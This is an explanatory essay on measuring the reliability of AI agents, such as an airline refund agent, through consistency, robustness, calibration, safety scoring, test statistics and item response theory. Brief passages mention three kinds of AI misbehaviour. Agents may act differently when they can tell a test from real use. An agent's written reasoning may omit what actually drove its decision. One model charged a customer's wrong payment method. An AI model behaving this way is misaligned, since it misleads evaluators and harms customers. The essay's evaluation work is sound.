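### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

To measure consistency, the evaluator runs each of *T* tasks several times and records the share of runs that succeeded, *p̂*. Outcome consistency is then

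$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A refund task that the agent gets right in three of five runs contributes 0.04. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so anyone who reuses the measure should take it from the 2026 conference version.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time.

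| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in five runs, averaged over tasks | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs, averaged over tasks | 80% | 99.97% |

For agent B, consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Agent A succeeds every time on four-fifths of the tasks and never on the others, so its chance of five successes in a row is still 80%.

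Most airlines would prefer agent A. If its failures all involve insured customers whose reasons aren't covered, the airline can send those customers to a person and let the agent handle everyone else. It can't do this with agent B, because any request might be one of the 20% that go wrong. If a perfect checker could reject mistakes before they took effect, agent B would be the better choice, because it nearly always succeeds within five attempts.

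The two agents also give different evidence about understanding. Agent A has probably failed to learn something specific, and the evaluator can look for that gap in the tasks the agent never solves. Agent B can evidently do every task, so it seems to have trouble applying what it has learned. But consistency isn't good in itself, because an agent that gets every request wrong also scores 1 for consistency.

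Measured scores will usually be too high if the evaluator uses only a few runs, because an erratic agent can succeed five times in a row by luck. With *K* runs per task, agent B's average measured score would be

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

where *p* is its true success rate. This gives about 0.49 with five runs and 0.37 with 50. An agent that tossed a coin for every decision would score about 0.2 with five runs, although its true consistency is 0.

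Customers may care only about the outcome, but an auditor also needs to know how the agent reached it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also check whether the agent uses the same kinds of action in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. If the refund agent sometimes opens a customer's booking before verifying her identity, it can create a security problem even if it reaches the right decision every time.

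### Rewording, faults and confidence

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under the original ones:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{original accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

If rewording the requests lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, its robustness is 0.75, the second rate divided by the first. The evaluator should also compare results task by task, because this ratio would still be 1 if rewording made the agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed.

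The reworded request has to ask for the same thing and be about as difficult, but rewording can accidentally make a question easier. In one of the published examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. One reworded version mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to work out the city. A person should check the new versions before anyone draws conclusions from them.

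For predictability, the main measure is the Brier score, which the researchers turn around so that higher is better:

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *c* is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of requests and always reports 80% confidence. Its confidence matches its success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.84. But its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to send to a person. If another agent had the same success rate but reported 95% confidence for its successes and 30% for its failures, it would score 0.98, and the airline could catch every failure by reviewing the low-confidence cases.

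Rabanser and colleagues asked for this confidence after the agent had finished. By then, a refund agent may already have cancelled the booking. The airline's evaluator should ask before the agent uses the cancellation tool, although the question might make the agent more careful than usual.

Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the violations are:

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

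The severity is 0.25 for a low-harm violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that commits low-harm violations in 10% of conversations scores 0.975. So does an agent that commits high-harm violations in 2.5% of conversations, for example by showing one customer another's personal data. Most airlines would consider the second agent much worse. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, and this formula can hide them too. The evaluator should report the worst violations individually.

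A violation can also matter when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the agent skips the identity check because a customer gave her booking reference without being asked. If she is the account holder, the outcome is fine, but a stranger who guessed the reference could get into the account in the same way.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves browsing the web, reading files and running code. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to 0 where the developer allowed it.

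Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. This variation would be harmless if every way worked, but the outcomes varied too.

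The models also differed widely in how well they coped with rewording, yet nearly all of them handled tool failures well. This seems odd, since a broken tool is a more serious problem than a casual turn of phrase. Part of the explanation may be that the simulated faults were mild. The test program made 20% of tool calls go wrong at first, but in the published code it then retried each one up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls would have failed for good:

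$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

An agent that made ten calls would then have met a lasting failure in about one run in five. The evaluator could easily set up a harder test by keeping the booking database down for a whole conversation.

Newer models, especially Claude models, were better at estimating how often they succeed. They were less good at identifying which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, if an airline had let the agent handle only the requests it was most confident about, most models would have been about as accurate as on requests picked at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have done better, and only modestly.

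Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. In earlier airline tests reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The newer study used GPT-4o as the grader. GPT-4o is older than most of the models it graded, so it may have missed some violations or reported some that did not happen.

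These results are good evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming much more consistent. They are weaker evidence about any particular agent, because the researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark. They also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since May. An airline would have to run the tests on its own agent.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the agent now handles 300 independent test requests without a failure. The airline might conclude that it never fails, but a rare failure could easily have been missed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a clean record would be about 5%:

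$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.049$$

So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. If the airline handles 10,000 refund requests a month, the agent could still get about 100 wrong.

If a system never fails in testing, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. After 30 runs without a failure, the rate could still be almost 10%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. Testing alone is therefore impractical for very rare disasters. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion hours without one. Regulators therefore also set design requirements, such as flight-critical software that behaves the same way every time. An airline can similarly cap each refund its agent issues, which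 limits the loss from any one mistake even if nobody knows how often the agent makes mistakes.

Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs, but if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the evaluator has only 26 independent results. Even if all 26 were successes, the failure rate on new tasks of the same kind could still be as high as 11%.

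The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. If 2% of ordinary requests are about storms, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the agent handles all six correctly, its failure rate on storm requests could still be 39%, and the airline would discover this during a storm, when such requests are most common. The evaluator should test rare but important kinds of request separately, and in much larger numbers than a random sample would include. If the agent can distinguish a test from real use, even a well-chosen sample may not show how it treats customers.

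*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence may no longer hold when those conditions change. If the airline switches to a newer model, edits the policy or renames a database field, it has to retest whatever the change affects, because the 300 clean runs were done before the change.

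Under Pan and colleagues' strict definition, a right answer that follows from invalid reasoning is a failure. If the system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, they count that as a success. Approving a valid refund because the customer sounded upset would therefore be a failure. This is sensible, because the agent would probably approve an invalid refund for the same reason. However, the evaluator can grade only the reasoning that the agent writes down, which may leave out what actually influenced the decision.

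### Predicting success on new tasks

No evaluator can sample every request an airline will ever receive, so it would be useful to predict how the agent will do on a new one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, offers a starting point. Its simplest model gives each test-taker an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *b*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

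A language model with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.5, and a 38% chance with a difficulty of 2. Researchers estimate these numbers from a table of which models got which questions right.

Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks measured the same ability. They hid a fifth of the results in such tables, fitted the formula to the rest, and checked how well it separated the hidden successes from the hidden failures. For knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the formula predicted the hidden results almost as well with one shared ability as with two separate ones.

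This isn't yet a forecast for new tasks. Every question also appeared in the results used to fit the formula, so the formula already had an estimate of how hard each one was. When an airline introduces a new kind of ticket, there are no results yet for requests about it, so the evaluator has to estimate their difficulty some other way.

METR's time horizons measure a task's difficulty only by how long a person needs to complete it, which leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. Rating each task on several demands is more promising. Bean and colleagues suggest doing this for GSM8K by recording how much reading comprehension and how much logical reasoning each problem requires, as Zhou and colleagues have done for other tests.

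The evaluator might rate each refund request by how many rules it involves, how much date arithmetic it needs, and how much the airline's policy differs from most airlines' policies. She could then use the agent's results on requests with similar ratings to predict its success rate on a new kind of ticket, and write the prediction down before testing it. If she predicts 90% for a new ticket that is cheap but fully refundable, and the agent manages only 40%, her ratings have probably left out something that affects its performance, perhaps a tendency to associate cheap tickets with strict terms. If her predictions keep coming true for new fares and unusual wordings, she has much better evidence of general reliability than another high average would provide, because she knows what the agent's success depends on.

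### Whether greater capability would make this unnecessary

Someone could object that these extra measurements are redundant. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. If models keep getting more accurate, they should also become more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument works only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far below that level on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same score can fail in very different ways, and developers who measure only accuracy won't see which problems to fix.

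The reply is convincing for today's agents, but the objection does contain some truth. If an agent's mean accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency must satisfy

$$(2a - 1)^2 \le C \le 1$$

because the average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, and agents A and B are the two extremes. At 99%, it has to be at least 0.96. A separate consistency score therefore becomes less informative as accuracy approaches 100%.

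This doesn't apply to robustness, since accuracy under one set of conditions doesn't constrain accuracy under another. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness. It doesn't apply to safety either. If an airline's AI agent makes a mistake in only one conversation in a hundred, the airline still needs to know whether the agent misspelt a name or cancelled a trip.

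Not every use calls for every kind of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas each time. They also think the required level of reliability should depend on how much a system does without supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of requests could still help an airline clerk who reviews its suggestions, but the airline shouldn't let it cancel bookings alone.

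### What the tests say about understanding

An agent can be reliable without understanding anything, as a lookup table that always gives the right answer about the cancellation policy would be. A person who understands the policy can still be unreliable, for example when she is exhausted. The evaluator's results therefore give only indirect evidence about understanding, by ruling out some explanations for the agent's performance.

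| Test | What a good result suggests | Why a bad result may not show a lack of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating requests | The agent has a stable way of deciding, which may or may not be the right one. | It may know the rule but apply it unsteadily. |
| Rewording requests | Its decisions don't depend on particular phrases. | The new wording may have changed the meaning. |
| Making tools fail | It can tell when it lacks a fact it needs. | It may understand refunds but misread an error message. |
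| Asking for confidence | It has some information about when it goes wrong. | It may follow the policy well but report on itself badly. |
| Grading severity | It avoids the worst mistakes, though it could do so by refusing everyone. | One misread number can cause a serious loss. |
| Using private cases with changed rules | It applies the rule it was given and not just a familiar one. | The case may demand some other skill, such as difficult arithmetic. |

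Millière and Buckner recommend borrowing practices from cognitive science, including new test material and controlled conditions that rule out superficial cues. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt the ones psychologists use on babies and animals.

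Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, seemed to do mathematics, tapping out answers with his hoof. He was usually right, but only if he could see someone who knew the answer, because he was responding to small movements that people made without noticing. Repeating or rewording the sums wouldn't have revealed this as long as the questioner knew the answer. Investigators discovered it by using questioners who didn't know.

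A refund test can contain the same kind of hint. If a language model plays the customers and its script says who deserves a refund, it may write more hesitantly when playing a customer who doesn't deserve one. The agent could then make the right decision in every run and with every wording without using the policy. The evaluator can prevent this by leaving the correct decision out of the script, or by having customers with different bookings send the same messages.

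An evaluator will learn most about understanding by combining the tests. Suppose she gives the agent a policy under which basic economy is refundable and business class isn't, repeats each request many times, rewords it, and makes sure the customers don't hint at the right decision. If the agent still decides correctly almost every time, luck, familiar phrases and hints are poor explanations. She would then have good reason to think the agent is applying the policy, although she would need other evidence to say how.
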